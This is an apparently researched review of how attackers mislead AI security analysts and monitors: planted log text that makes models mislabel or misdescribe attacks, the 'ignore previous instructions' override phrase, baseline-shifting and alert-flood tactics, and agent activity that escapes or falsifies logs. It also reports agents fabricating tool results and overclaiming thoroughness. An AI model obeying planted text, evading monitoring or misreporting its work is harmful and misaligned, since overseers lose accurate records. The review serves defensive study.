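They compared four ways of wording the planted text. A direct override tells the model to ignore its instructions. A persona hijack poses as a note from someone with authority, such as a SOC administrator. Context manipulation imitates the formatting around the log, for instance by adding a fake end-of-entry marker followed by a forged verdict. An obfuscated payload disguises an instruction as encoded text.

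For each test they generated 200 log entries, 120 of which recorded attacks, and added planted text to one attacker-controlled field in each of the 120. The analyst was gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. It worked under four conditions:

- With no defence, it received the raw fields and a one-line description of its role.
- With structured prompting, tags marked each field, and the instructions said that the contents were untrusted data.
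- With sanitisation, a filter also removed suspicious keywords.
- With constrained output, the tags stayed but the filter didn't, and the model's answer had to be one of a few fixed labels or prewritten sentences.

Four wordings, four conditions and three tasks make 48 combinations. The table gives the attacker's success rate with no defence, then with constrained output.

| Planted text | Attack labelled benign | Misleading summary | Unsafe advice |
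|---|---|---|---|
| Direct override | 0% → 0% | 7% → 0% | 9% → 1% |
| Persona hijack | 68% → 33% | 49% → 24% | 34% → 20% |
| Context manipulation | 17% → 16% | 96% → 38% | 39% → 10% |
| Obfuscated payload | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Direct overrides such as "ignore previous instructions" never got an attack labelled benign under any of the four conditions, probably because model makers train against this well-known phrasing. Pandey and Bhujang had also written a simulated analyst based on earlier research, which predicted that direct overrides would succeed 92% of the time without defences. A SOC that tests its AI analyst only with direct overrides will learn very little about how easily the analyst can be misled.

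Averaged over all the wordings and tasks, the attack success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with constrained output, the best of the four conditions. That average makes the defence look better than it is, because half of it comes from two wordings that hardly ever worked, and a real attacker would use the others. Those others, persona hijacks and context manipulation, averaged about 51% with no defence and 24% with constrained output.

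The best defence also depends on the task. Structured prompting alone cut the rate of persona hijacks in labelling to 15%, less than half the rate under constrained output. For summaries, the keyword filter kept the rate of context manipulation to 27%, compared with 38% under constrained output. Constrained output takes effect only after the model has read the planted text, so it limits what the model can write but doesn't stop the text from influencing how the model interprets the alert. Pandey and Bhujang didn't test the keyword filter and constrained output together.

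### Why summaries fail more than labels

Planted text can influence a summary of a log entry in more ways than it can influence a label. Labelling takes one judgement, which an obvious database attack in the entry largely determines. Summarising also involves choosing what matters, what to leave out and how serious to sound. In one example, the log contained an unmistakable SQL injection, but gpt-4o-mini described it as routine application traffic.

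The scoring was also stricter about what counted as a successful attack on labels than on summaries. An attack succeeded if the summary left it out, but not if the label was "suspicious" instead of "malicious". Such downgrades were rare, though, at under 8% in every classification test, so they can't explain the gap between 17% and 96%.

When context manipulation worked on summaries, the model usually omitted the attack or played it down, and almost never called the event benign outright. A safety check that searches summaries for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of these failures.

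### Changing who did it

A summary can also report an attack but name the wrong machine as its source. LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* describes tests by a consultant at SpiderLabs, the security company's research team. He planted instructions in three kinds of log and had a different model summarise each one. The models that summarised the web server log and the remote login log followed his instructions to replace the sender's network address with one he had chosen and not to mention the change.

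The third example used a failed Windows login. Microsoft's documentation suggested that a username could have only 20 characters, which would leave little room for instructions, but Windows recorded 120 characters in the username field and another 120 in the domain field. Microsoft decided that this didn't need an immediate fix. The model reported that someone had tried to log in as administrator from the payroll workstation, which was not involved, and recommended investigating that machine's address. An analyst who followed this advice would have investigated the wrong computer while the attacker worked elsewhere.

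This comes close to inventing an event, because the failed login was real but no login attempt came from payroll. None of LevelBlue's three examples hides an attack completely, though LevelBlue claims that attackers can do this. The misleading summaries in *Poisoning the Watchtower* come close. LevelBlue's demonstration gives one response per example, from unnamed models with no defences, so it shows that the trick is possible but not how often it works. The log entries still contained the true addresses, and an analyst who opened them would also have seen the planted text.

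Analysts don't always open the log entries behind an AI summary. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* describes a flaw in Google's AI assistant for cloud customers. When a customer asked about recent activity, text that an attacker had planted in a log could make the assistant display a phishing link. The customer had to click "Additional prompt details" to see the log entry that produced it. Tenable reported the flaw in December 2024, and by March 2025 Google had stopped the assistant from displaying clickable links in log summaries. That removes one way to exploit the flaw, but it doesn't prevent planted text from distorting the rest of the summary.

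### Newer models

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024, is poor at triaging security alerts even when nobody is trying to fool it. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested several models on ordinary alerts. GPT-4o-mini judged 75% of them correctly on one dataset and 51% on another, while GPT-5 scored 98% and 97%. Most of GPT-4o-mini's mistakes were harmless alerts that it classified as attacks. If it had the same tendency in Pandey and Bhujang's tests, the persona hijacks had to overcome it, which makes their 68% result more impressive.

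Results from one weak model don't show how often a stronger one would fail, and models differed enormously in Shah's LogJack tests. In *The blind sentinel*, by the Emerging Evaluations Project, an attack on an AI log summariser succeeded in 16.1% of 2,250 runs across five open-source models.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) reports the most informative test on 2026 models. Canale simulated the systems of a company with 200 employees and had two Google models, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and Gemini 4, triage the alerts. Fixed, instruction-like text almost never misled them. It caused flash-lite to close the alerts for one attack and did not cause Gemini 4 to close the alerts for any.

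Canale then tested an attacker that could learn from feedback. A language model wrote text for the fields the attacker controlled, received feedback on whether the AI analyst had closed the alert, and tried again. Against flash-lite, the attack succeeded in 22% of cases on the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. Against Gemini 4, it succeeded in 17% of cases on the first attempt, and the rate was still 17% after three more attempts.

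The texts that misled the models were cover stories, such as a claim that the company's engineers had authorised a debugging tool for an urgent fix. The models had instructions to treat every field as untrusted data, which helps them ignore commands. But a cover story is a false statement about what happened, much like the false diagnoses that fool repair agents, and contains no command to ignore.

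These percentages come from only 27 cases for flash-lite and 24 for Gemini 4, in a simulation by a single researcher. The attacker also learned every verdict, which a real intruder usually couldn't. But the models made serious mistakes even without planted text, so an attacker whose activity already looks routine may not need to plant any. In a broader test, the models removed about 90% of the false alarms but also closed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the earlier stages had detected.

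Tests on malicious code had similar results. Techzine's *Cloudflare* reports that Cloudflare tested seven models and found that reassuring comments nearly halved detection when they made up less than 1% of a file. The models treated larger amounts as suspicious.

Criminals already write text aimed at AI systems, at least in email. IT Brew reports that Sublime Security, an email security company, found phishing messages padded with harmless text in a font too small for people to see, including one that contained an entire romance novel. Sublime's engineer had seen a few dozen cases in a week, but said, "We did not see it work". None of the studies here documents a criminal suppressing a SOC alert through log text.

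### Agentic Cloud Decoys

Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) argue in *Agentic Cloud Decoys* that designers should assume from the start that the attacker wrote part of the telemetry. Their July 2026 system is built around a decoy storage folder on Amazon's cloud, with a name that suggests financial archives. Honest users have no reason to open it. When someone does, an AI agent collects the related records and writes an incident report.

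A decoy makes the problem worse in one respect, because defenders set it up for attackers to interact with. An attacker who can save files in it can name them anything and expect a defender to read the names.

The design separates the fields Amazon determines in each record (time, network address, access key, account identity, folder, action and error code) from those the requester supplies (the file name and the description of their software). The system treats records as one incident if they share the same address, key, identity and folder, with no gap longer than 15 minutes. Amazon determines all the fields used for this grouping, so an attacker can't use wording to disguise which records belong together.

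An attacker can still make the system split one intrusion into separate incidents by switching to a new address or access key, or by waiting. In one of the paper's tests, a 20-minute pause caused the system to report a single intrusion as two unrelated ones. The paper describes a later step that would join such incidents, but it hasn't been built.

The system also gives each of the agent's tools only the read permissions it needs, so planted text might lead the agent to look up the wrong thing but can't make it delete anything.

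The remaining protections exist only on paper, as Manivannan and Alharthi say plainly. They specify four:

- The system should shorten client-supplied text and neutralise its special characters when it first receives a record.
- The code that links events should compare scrambled fingerprints of that text, called hashes, and never the text itself.
- The prompt should enclose the text in a marked region and tell the model that it contains data.
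- The finished report should display the text in a way that can't alter the report's layout.

Neutralising special characters should help against forged markers. Marking the text as data is roughly the same as Pandey and Bhujang's structured prompting, and context manipulation still spoiled 75% of summaries when that was used. None of the four measures does much against a cover story, such as a file name with a note that auditors requested the copy, because the name is short and contains no special characters or instructions.

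The design also requires every factual claim in a report to follow from the evidence that the agent collected. This is a good defence against fabrication by the model but a weaker one against deception by an attacker, because the attacker's file name is part of the evidence, and a report that quotes it accurately can still mislead its reader.

Manivannan and Alharthi tested the system on ten simulated intrusions, none of which included planted instructions. By their own scoring, it reconstructed nine completely and one partly. The paper has the placeholder "FIXME" where it should name the models, so the result is hard to interpret or repeat. They propose a sensible test for planted text, which would check whether the model follows it, whether it triggers an unintended tool call, and whether the system's report quotes it. The report should quote the text because it is evidence of what the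 attacker did.

This is also why a SOC can't simply copy AIOpsShield, the defence that hides everything an outsider wrote. In an SQL injection, the outsider's text is the attack, so hiding that text would hide the attack from the analyst.

### Limiting what the model decides

Another approach is to keep most of the log away from the model. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (Luo, Piet and Wagner, 2026) presents Sieve, a system in which an analyst asks a question in plain English and a language model writes a short program to answer it. The program then searches the full log, and text written to persuade a model has no effect on it. On complex questions, Sieve's average error rate was 0.10, compared with 0.34 for the kind of script an analyst might write in a hurry.

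Some risk remains, because Sieve may include sample log lines in the prompt to show the model their format, and one of those lines could contain planted text. But the program runs without access to the network or the file system, and the analyst can inspect it. The larger limitation is that Sieve only answers questions someone has thought to ask, so it can't replace triage.

For triage, Canale recommends a fixed policy that decides which alerts the model may close. Other software scores the risk of each alert from 0 to 1, and anything at 0.9 or above goes straight to a person. The model can close the rest only if it states a confidence of at least 0.9. In three simulated runs, the earlier stages detected 127 attacks, of which 102 reached people regardless of the model's conclusion. Gemini 4 decided whether the other 25 reached people, and all of them did. The adaptive attacker targeted seven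 of those 25 and failed to hide any. It twice got an alert closed, but the same attack had set off another alert that the attacker's text couldn't reach.

In three further runs, Gemini 4 lost four attacks, so the policy reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. The confidence threshold is also only as reliable as the model's estimate of its own confidence. Canale trained a small model to replace Gemini, and it reported a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, so the threshold never stopped it from closing an alert. One version of this model lost 15 of the 25 attacks.

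## False reports, shifted baselines and floods of alerts

Planted text can only mislead a monitor that interprets language. Much monitoring is done by programs that only do arithmetic, such as counting failures, averaging traffic or comparing today's figures with last month's. An attacker can still mislead these programs with false numbers, which a filter for hostile wording won't find.

### Poisoned success rates

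Zhang and colleagues describe a hypothetical coding agent that picks software libraries by their past success rates. Some invented figures show how little it would take to mislead it. Suppose that library A, which is sound, has succeeded in 950 of 1,000 uses (95%), and library B, which is malicious, has succeeded in 45 of 50 (90%). The agent recommends A.

The attacker now sends false failure reports about A. After 55 of them, A's rate is 950 in 1,055, or 90.05%, and A still leads. The 56th lowers it to 89.96%, and the agent switches to B. The attacker could instead send 51 false successes for B, whose rate moves easily because its history is short. The smallest attack combines the two, using 18 false failures for A and 25 false successes for B, or 43 false reports against 1,050 honest ones.

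Designers can make the agent rely less on short histories by ranking each library on the low end of a confidence interval instead of its raw rate. With the 95% Wilson interval, a standard formula, the attacker would need about 125 false successes for B instead of 51. This helps, but a script can send 125 reports almost as easily as 51.

Limiting each source's weight does more, because the attacker then has to obtain more accounts. Suppose the agent counts at most five reports per account on each library, and honest accounts rarely send more. If one account sends 56 false failures, only five count, and A stays at 94.5%. The attacker needs 12 accounts, or five if each also reports five false successes for B. The limit therefore protects the agent only to the extent that accounts are hard to get, and it helps little where anyone can open them automatically. The same is true of limits on fake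 ratings of agents.

Zhang and colleagues give 90% as an example of too large a share of a tool's failures coming from one source. That threshold would miss this attack even if it came from one account, because tool A already had 50 genuine failures and the 56 false ones make up only 53% of the total. For user ratings, they also suggest looking for bursts and for submissions at fixed intervals, which usually come from scripts. The same checks should work on success reports until the attacker randomises the timing.

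A more basic problem is that library B may really work. If it does its advertised job while stealing passwords, it will have real successes, and the agent's recommendations will bring it more. The success rate records only whether code ran, so even perfectly accurate telemetry could rank a malicious library first. An agent that chooses software this way needs a separate security check, such as a list of approved libraries.

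### Moving a baseline

An anomaly detector estimates what is normal for some metric and raises an alert when a value departs too far from it. A simple kind keeps a moving average, m. When a new value x arrives, m becomes

(1 − a)m + ax

where a is the weight of the newest value. The detector raises an alert if x is above m + ks. Here s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely values normally spread around the average, and k sets how unusual a value has to be.

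An attacker who can influence x can keep it at exactly m + ks without triggering an alert. Each such value raises the average by aks. With a = 0.05 and k = 3, the average rises by 0.15 standard deviations per step, or three standard deviations in 20 steps if s stays fixed.

Suppose the shop's refund agent normally pays 30 refunds an hour, with a standard deviation of 5, so the detector raises an alert above 45. The attacker brings the hourly total to 45 in the first hour and raises it by 0.75 each hour after that. After 20 hours, the average is 45 and the alert threshold is 60. An hour with 60 refunds no longer triggers an alert, though it would have at the start.

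Many detectors also re-estimate s, which lets the average shift faster. If the detector updates s² to (1 − a)s² + a(x − m)², every value at the threshold multiplies s² by 1.4. Each step is therefore larger than the last, and after 20 steps the average has moved about 23 of the original standard deviations. By then the shop is paying hundreds of refunds an hour, which somebody would probably notice even without a detector.

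Kloft and Laskov (2010) worked out the general case in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. Their detector tracks the centre of multidimensional data and flags any point more than a fixed distance, the radius, from it. They assume that the attacker can add points but can't change existing ones, and always knows where the centre is. An attacker who can watch the same traffic can estimate it. They proved that the best attack on a moving average places each new point at the edge of the normal region, in the direction the attacker wants the centre to move. If the detector has a memory of n points, the centre moves by i/n of the radius after i attack points. The refund detector corresponds to n = 20, since a = 1/n, and its radius is three standard deviations, so this formula gives the same answer as before.

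They also examined a detector that makes room for each new point by discarding the stored point most similar to it. In simulations with 100 stored points, the centre still moved in proportion to the number of attack points, even though this rule preserves variety in the stored data. When the data had many dimensions, the centre moved faster than with a plain moving average.

A detector that never discards old data is harder to shift, because each new point has less weight than the one before. The number of points an attacker needs therefore grows exponentially with the distance. Starting from 20 honest points, an attacker needs at least 35 points to move the centre by one radius, 382 for three radii and 2,949 for five. Against a moving average with n = 20, the figures are 20, 60 and 100.

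The other restriction limits the attacker's share of the data. Suppose the attacker supplies a fraction v of the points, and the centre has already moved by D radii. Each attack point pushes it a further 1/n of a radius, and each honest point pulls it back by D/n radii on average. These balance when v = (1 − v)D, so the expected shift never exceeds v/(1 − v) radii, however long the attack lasts. The limit is a ninth of a radius for an attacker who supplies 10% of the points, and a full radius for one who supplies half. The proof assumes that honest behaviour doesn't change and, at this stage, that the detector accepts every honest point.

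This bound doesn't apply to hourly refund counts, because the attacker's refunds are part of every hour's total. The nearest equivalent is to limit how many refunds per customer count towards the average. With a limit of two, the attacker needs eight customer accounts to add 15 refunds. The detector should apply the limit only to the totals it learns from and still check the full totals for alerts. Otherwise it would miss a single customer who received 100 refunds.

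### When behaviour really changes

Operators use moving averages because businesses change. Suppose refunds rise permanently from 30 an hour to 42 because the shop has more customers. A moving average with a = 0.05 closes 64% of the gap in 20 hours. A detector that averages its whole history of 1,000 hours closes 2% in that time and takes about six weeks to get halfway. Until it catches up, it raises false alarms on busy but ordinary hours.

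An attacker can't shift a frozen reference period, such as a particular month that engineers have checked, by feeding in new values. But the period never adapts, so a growing business will set off more and more alerts until someone chooses a new one. If an attack is under way during the new period, the monitoring will treat it as normal. A sensible arrangement uses a moving average to catch sudden jumps and a frozen period to catch slow drift, and has a person find the reason for any lasting gap before changing the reference.

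Robust statistics are summaries, such as the median, that a few extreme values can't move far. If an attacker raised one of the last 20 hours to 1,000 refunds, the mean would jump from 30 to 78.5, but the median would barely change. However, attackers who stay below the alert threshold use many moderate values. If they raise five of the 20 hours to 45, the mean rises to about 34 and the median to about 32, so using the median helps only a little. Once they control more than half the hours, they control the median too. The median is also slow to reflect real growth, because a few high hours barely move it.

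None of these methods can distinguish an attack from growth using the refund counts alone, since both could produce the same gradual rise. Kloft and Laskov suggest that a detector should stop learning when false alarms become frequent, because honest points begin to fall outside the normal region once an attacker has moved it. A detector that flags only high values would not raise these false alarms, because an upward shift leaves the honest points below the normal region. If the refund detector also flagged counts below m − ks, the 20-hour attack would have raised that lower limit to 30, and about half of the shop's ordinary hours would have triggered an alert.

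### Tampering with learned network defenders

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, using a numerical reward for its actions and adjusting its behaviour to increase that reward. Researchers have used it to train programs that defend computer networks. According to *Beyond CAGE* (2022), these programs typically take intrusion alerts as input, but some alerts are false and some attacks trigger none. The defender has to tolerate some of these errors, and an attacker can add more.

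Molina-Markham and colleagues, from MITRE and the US National Security Agency, demonstrated this in *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense*. An attacker on a simulated ten-machine network tried to steal a valuable file. The defender saw only counts of events, such as file copies, web requests, network scans and failed logins. At each step it could isolate a machine or move it to a decoy network. It earned the most reward for trapping the attacker among decoys and lost some for disrupting machines not involved in the attack.

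When the attacker behaved in known ways, the results depended heavily on the training method. The best defender learned to let the attacker steal a fake file, while some others let the attacker take the real one most of the time. The researchers then had the attacker mix in actions that normal users perform. A defender trained with the previously best method never learned a suitable strategy, and the attacker stole the real file most of the time.

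Every event counted in this experiment really happened and the attacker edited no logs, so checks on the integrity of the records would have found nothing. But the attacker needed elevated privileges on compromised machines, including the ability to replace any program on them, though it could not reach the network's own controllers and switches. The evidence is also thin, consisting of learning curves for one small network, with no success rates. The defender trained against the deceptive attacker, so the experiment doesn't show how a defender that was already fully trained would cope with the same deception.

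Molina-Markham, Winder and Ridley (2021) argue in *Network Defense is Not a Game* that this indirect route is more realistic than direct tampering, because encryption and similar measures can protect logs and traffic from alteration. Their argument holds for records crossing the network. It is less convincing for events that a compromised machine reports about itself, since an attacker who can replace programs on that machine may be able to falsify a count before it is protected.

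Other work assumes an attacker with direct control over the data. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (2019) studies an attacker who alters the network states that a defender observes in training. It reports that in the same team's earlier experiments, poisoned training led the defender to make poor decisions and left a significantly larger part of the network compromised. Burbano, in *WIP: Steerability of Autonomous Cyber-Defense Agents by Meta-Attackers*, formally analyses how an attacker who has partly compromised a defence agent could steer it. The analysis aims to identify which components would give an attacker the largest advantage, so that defenders can protect those first. According to Pasquini and colleagues, the attacker in the later paper by Burbano, Sasahara and Cardenas can change or create logs and alerts at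 will.

*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that the attacker controls a fraction of the channels that carry telemetry, and can suppress, insert, replay or distort logs only on those. The distorted logs make unrelated events look connected, so a defence that relies on correlations can mistake harmless activity for an attack.

An attacker with this kind of control can calculate what to falsify. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows that choosing the best sequence of manipulations is a standard planning problem, which the attacker can solve with the usual methods. The result covers both false observations and false rewards.

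All of these attackers start with more access than the outsider in AIOpsDoom, who only sends requests to a public website. An outsider can still influence some of the counts that a learned defender reads, for example by failing to log in to an exposed machine thousands of times. These experiments don't show whether that would be enough to mislead a defender.

### Floods of alerts

An attacker can defeat a monitor that works perfectly by triggering more alerts than its operators have time to read. *RADAMS* (2021) calls this an informational denial-of-service attack. Kloft and Laskov mention an extreme version, in which junk data causes so many false alarms that the operator switches the detector off.

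Security teams are already overloaded with alerts. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) cites more than 17,000 alerts a week at a typical large company, over half of them considered false. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, reports that only about 0.01% of daily alerts in one large operation were linked to a real attack. At that rate, about two of 17,000 alerts would be linked to one.

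The survey defines an uninvestigated rate, the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. Suppose a team can review 2,500 alerts a day and normally receives 2,400. One day an attacker sets off 7,600 more, so the team reviews 2,500 of 10,000 and the uninvestigated rate is 75%. If the team works through alerts in order of arrival, it is now three days behind. The backlog shrinks by only 100 alerts a day, so clearing it takes 75 days. For much of that time, an intruder could act for a day or more before anyone reviewed the resulting alerts.

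If the team instead abandons the backlog and reviews a random quarter of that day's alerts, an intrusion that set off one alert has a 75% chance of being missed, while one that set off ten has only about a 6% chance. This is a good reason to have several independent detectors, although these figures assume that a tired analyst recognises the real alert when reading it.

The important unknown is how far that assumption fails. The figures above measure ordinary alert volume, not how many real attacks analysts miss during a deliberate flood. *CORTEX* (2025) cites the best-known case, the breach of the US retailer Target, as an example of a company overwhelmed by noise although its security vendor's product had raised alerts. That noise was ordinary, and a deliberate flood would presumably be worse.

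Software that merges repeated alerts defends well against a crude flood because it turns 7,600 copies of one alert into a single item. An attacker then has to vary the alerts. Software that ranks alerts is easier to exploit. Some tools rank partly by how rare an event is, and *Cutting the Fuse* notes that they work poorly against intruders who use ordinary system commands. An attacker could make this worse by shifting the baseline, performing an action harmlessly many times before using it in an attack.

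AI triage also means an attacker needs more false alerts to overwhelm a team. If it removed 90% of false alarms, as in Canale's simulation, it would cut 7,600 extra alerts to 760, but a team that could handle only 100 more a day would still fall behind.

Limits on each source also help here, but a poorly designed limit can hide an attack. If a team mutes any machine that raises more than 100 alerts in a day, an attacker can set off 100 false ones on a machine and then break into it unobserved. It is safer to cap the time spent on each machine's alerts and review a random sample of them. Reviewers then have time for the other machines when a few produce a flood of alerts, and an intruder can't be sure that the noisy machines are unwatched.

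## Missing and invented entries in an agent's own log

The harness that runs an AI agent usually also writes the agent's log. If the harness omits or invents an entry, there may be no other record to check the log against. This makes the log more exposed than it would be if an attacker had to work through records written by someone else's software, as when flooding a monitor or planting text in a web server's log.

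### Logging from inside the agent's process

AgentTrace, the framework from AlSayyad and colleagues that wraps an agent's methods, sorts its events into three groups. Operational events cover the methods, cognitive events cover prompts, answers and any reasoning the model writes out, and contextual events cover requests to outside systems such as websites and databases. A refund might produce one of each: a call to the refund method, the model's reasoning about the complaint, and a web request to the payment service.

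If the logging fails, the agent keeps running. AlSayyad and colleagues list this as a strength, and for most businesses it is, since a broken log shouldn't take down a working service. But it also means the agent can act unrecorded. Their paper doesn't measure how many events the framework misses.

An entry can also be present but of little use. AgentTrace records only a summary of each method's arguments, such as how many there were. An auditor couldn't find out who got the money from an entry showing only that the refund method received two arguments and returned normally. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, call such an action covered but not recoverable. They also point out that one field missing from a log's format can make a whole class of rules uncheckable, however many events the log contains. If the format has no field for the approver, nobody can use the log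 to check that a manager approved every refund over £100.

### Actions that never reach a wrapper

A wrapper records only the calls that go through it. AgentTrace wraps public methods, and a developer can restrict it to a chosen list, so a private method or one left off the list produces no operational event. AgentTrace also patches some web and database libraries, but calls to other libraries bypass those patches.

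The log misses much more when an agent can run shell commands. The wrapper records that the agent started a script, but the script runs as a separate process without wrappers, so it can read files, send data and start other programs without those actions being logged. *AgentSight* (2025), a paper on a system that monitors agents from the operating system, calls application-level tools such as Langfuse, LangSmith and Datadog "fundamentally blind" to such actions.

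A process can also outlast the call that started it. *AgentLoupe* (2026) describes an attack in which an agent installs a job in cron, the standard Unix scheduler. The agent's log contains the conversation and the installation. Cron later runs the job, which opens a connection that gives the attacker a command line on the machine. Neither the run nor the connection appears in the agent's log, because cron runs the job without involving the agent's framework.

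*Agent-Warden* (2026) describes a simpler version, in which a script starts a background process and exits immediately. The wrapper then emits a normal "complete" event while the background process is still running. Observers in the operating system's kernel can follow such processes, but a wrapper can't.

### Entries lost on the way out

Logging software usually puts finished spans in a queue, and an exporter sends them in batches to avoid slowing the agent down. According to a comment in *batch_span_processor.go*, Debian's copy of OpenTelemetry's batching code for Go, the code does nothing if it has no exporter. In that case, the agent would run normally, but the monitor would receive no traces from it.

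A partial loss is harder to notice. AgentTrace writes operational and cognitive events to a local file but sends contextual events mainly through OpenTelemetry, falling back to the file when an export fails. But if someone switches OpenTelemetry off, the framework doesn't patch the web and database libraries, so it has no requests to record. The file would still fill with entries about methods and reasoning, and would look complete to anyone who didn't know what else it should contain.

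Queues also have size limits, and OpenSearch's *Batching & Performance*, a guide for operators, lists sizes between 2,048 and 8,192 spans. When the queue is full, new spans are lost, according to Mintlify's *batch processing*, a copy of OpenTelemetry's Rust documentation. If the connection to the collector stalls and the refund agent produces 3,000 spans before it recovers, a queue of 2,048 loses the last 952. Because the most recent spans are the ones lost, a deliberate flood could remove the record of an action that follows it.

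Some components count the spans they drop, and OpenSearch advises operators to watch those counts. From a count of 952, an operator can tell how many spans are missing but not what they contained. The Go code also has an option to make the program wait when the queue is full, which saves the records but means a logging problem can delay the agent.

### Results the agent never obtained

A harness can work perfectly and still record something false, because it records what the model wrote. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tested agents whose tools had failed. In 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt, the agent stated a value that it didn't have or invented a reason for withholding one. Nearly all of the variation depended on whether the tool's response explicitly indicated the failure. Agents reported the failure honestly when it did, so clearer error messages would prevent many of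 these false statements.

False statements can also lead to further records. In one run in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent clicked through a travel booking without capturing the page as instructed, and said it could see the reservation details. It then created two real calendar events with flight numbers and a "confirmed" status. Someone checking the calendar would have taken the events as confirmation of the booking, although they were based on the same unsupported claim.

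Agents also overstate how thorough they have been. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of incomplete runs were misleading because the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap.

An accurate log of the agent's steps is a good defence against fabrication. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) marks a run as fabricated if the final answer claims a tool result but the step log contains no tool output. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes a second model that checks the agent's work against the tools' actual outputs during the run, and reports that this reduced fabrication. Both methods compare the model's account with entries that ordinary code wrote, so they depend on the model being unable to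 change those entries.

### Fault, compromise or falsification

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes a hypothetical but realistic case. A firm's agent keeps a log with valid signatures. The log lists three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway delivered four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed the log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account.

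A missing or false entry can have three causes, and each calls for a different response. In a fault, the software accidentally loses or garbles a record, as when a queue overflows. In an outside compromise, an intruder changes the wrapper, the settings or a library that the agent depends on. In falsification, the agent itself bypasses or edits the log.

Engineers can often identify a fault by repeating the conditions, since a bug that drops one kind of entry should drop it again. A gap due to overload should also coincide with a rise in the count of dropped spans. Neither test is conclusive, because an intruder can cause an overload on purpose. The causes can also be mixed, as when an agent follows instructions planted in a web page and switches off its own logging on behalf of an outsider. A false statement from a model is weak evidence of intent to deceive, because unclear error messages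 often lead to such statements.

### The Hearsay experiment

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) compared the logs of five coding harnesses with a second record kept outside the harnesses. Three are products for programmers (aider, cline and opencode) and two are research tools (SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent). The study ran 14 programming tasks of at most seven minutes each, using Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro or GPT-5.5.

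To create the second record, which the paper calls a ledger, a proxy copied every message between the harness and the model, and other software logged every process that started and every file that changed. The researchers then compared the ledger with the harness's log. An item found only in the ledger was an omission, and an item found only in the log was an invention or an alteration.

The comparison uncovered a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but its log contains neither the reply nor the rejection. It also rejects calls that have an argument it doesn't accept, and omits them from its log. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the log, spread across 19 runs. SWE-agent hadn't carried out the rejected calls, so the log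 omitted only attempts. An overseer may still care a great deal about attempts, for instance if an agent tried to email a customer's data, hit a block, and reworded the message until it went through.

Across 365 unaltered logs, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, 31 of them from SWE-agent.

They then deliberately made a harness falsify its log. Using aider with Claude Sonnet 5, they replaced the one method that adds the model's replies to the log. (AgentTrace installs its wrappers in much the same way.) In 14 runs, the altered method left out the model's first reply. In the other 14, it added a paragraph at the end that the model had not written, with the claim that the agent had rerun the tests and that they had all passed.

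The researchers had also given aider's log a hash chain, which links the entries so that later edits can be detected. The chain verified in all 28 runs, but comparing the log with the ledger revealed all 14 omissions and all 14 inventions. The comparison flagged none of 28 ordinary aider logs. The counts were the same when the researchers repeated the test with the harness cut off from every network route except the proxy.

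Zhao correctly reports that the hash chain detected none of 28 falsified runs and the outside log detected all 28. But those runs cover only two kinds of falsification, each repeated on 14 tasks, with one model and a harness that handled each task in a single turn. The small sample hardly matters for the hash chain, because the harness computed the chain over whatever it had written, so the chain would have verified however many runs there were. The outside log's perfect score is less certain to carry over to other settings, and the study's larger tests are a better guide to its performance.

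The researchers changed the harness without the model's involvement, as an intruder or a dishonest operator might, so the experiment also doesn't show agents falsifying their logs.

### Readers and the ledger

For the larger tests, Dai and colleagues copied finished logs and removed, added or altered one entry in each copy (for example, by turning a failed test into a pass). They refined the changes until a model that saw the original and the changed copy side by side could no longer reliably tell which was which. Models and people then read single logs and judged whether someone had changed them.

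| Reader or check | Altered logs flagged | Unaltered logs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |
| Ledger, runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Ledger, runs with GPT-5.5 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The readers all judged the same 115 pairs of logs, while the ledger results come from other runs. The figure of 1 in 115 makes the ledger check look better than it should, because the researchers wrote some of the exceptions for harmless differences after seeing those logs. With only the exceptions named beforehand, the check flagged 37. The GPT-5.5 result is stronger evidence, since the researchers set every rule before the first run.

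Readers found omissions especially hard to detect. When Dai and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 directly whether the aider logs were faithful, it rejected all 14 logs with the invented paragraph, which described tests whose output appeared nowhere. It rejected 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 honest logs. When they asked it only what had happened in the run, it quoted the invented paragraph as the agent's own report every time.

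They also gave a model the checking rules and had it write 100 false entries designed to pass. The original check caught all 65 that contained new text but missed all 35 that reused a genuine passage from the log. After the first 50 attempts, the researchers wrote a one-line fix that caught all of the second 50, but the stricter rule also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 genuine cline logs.

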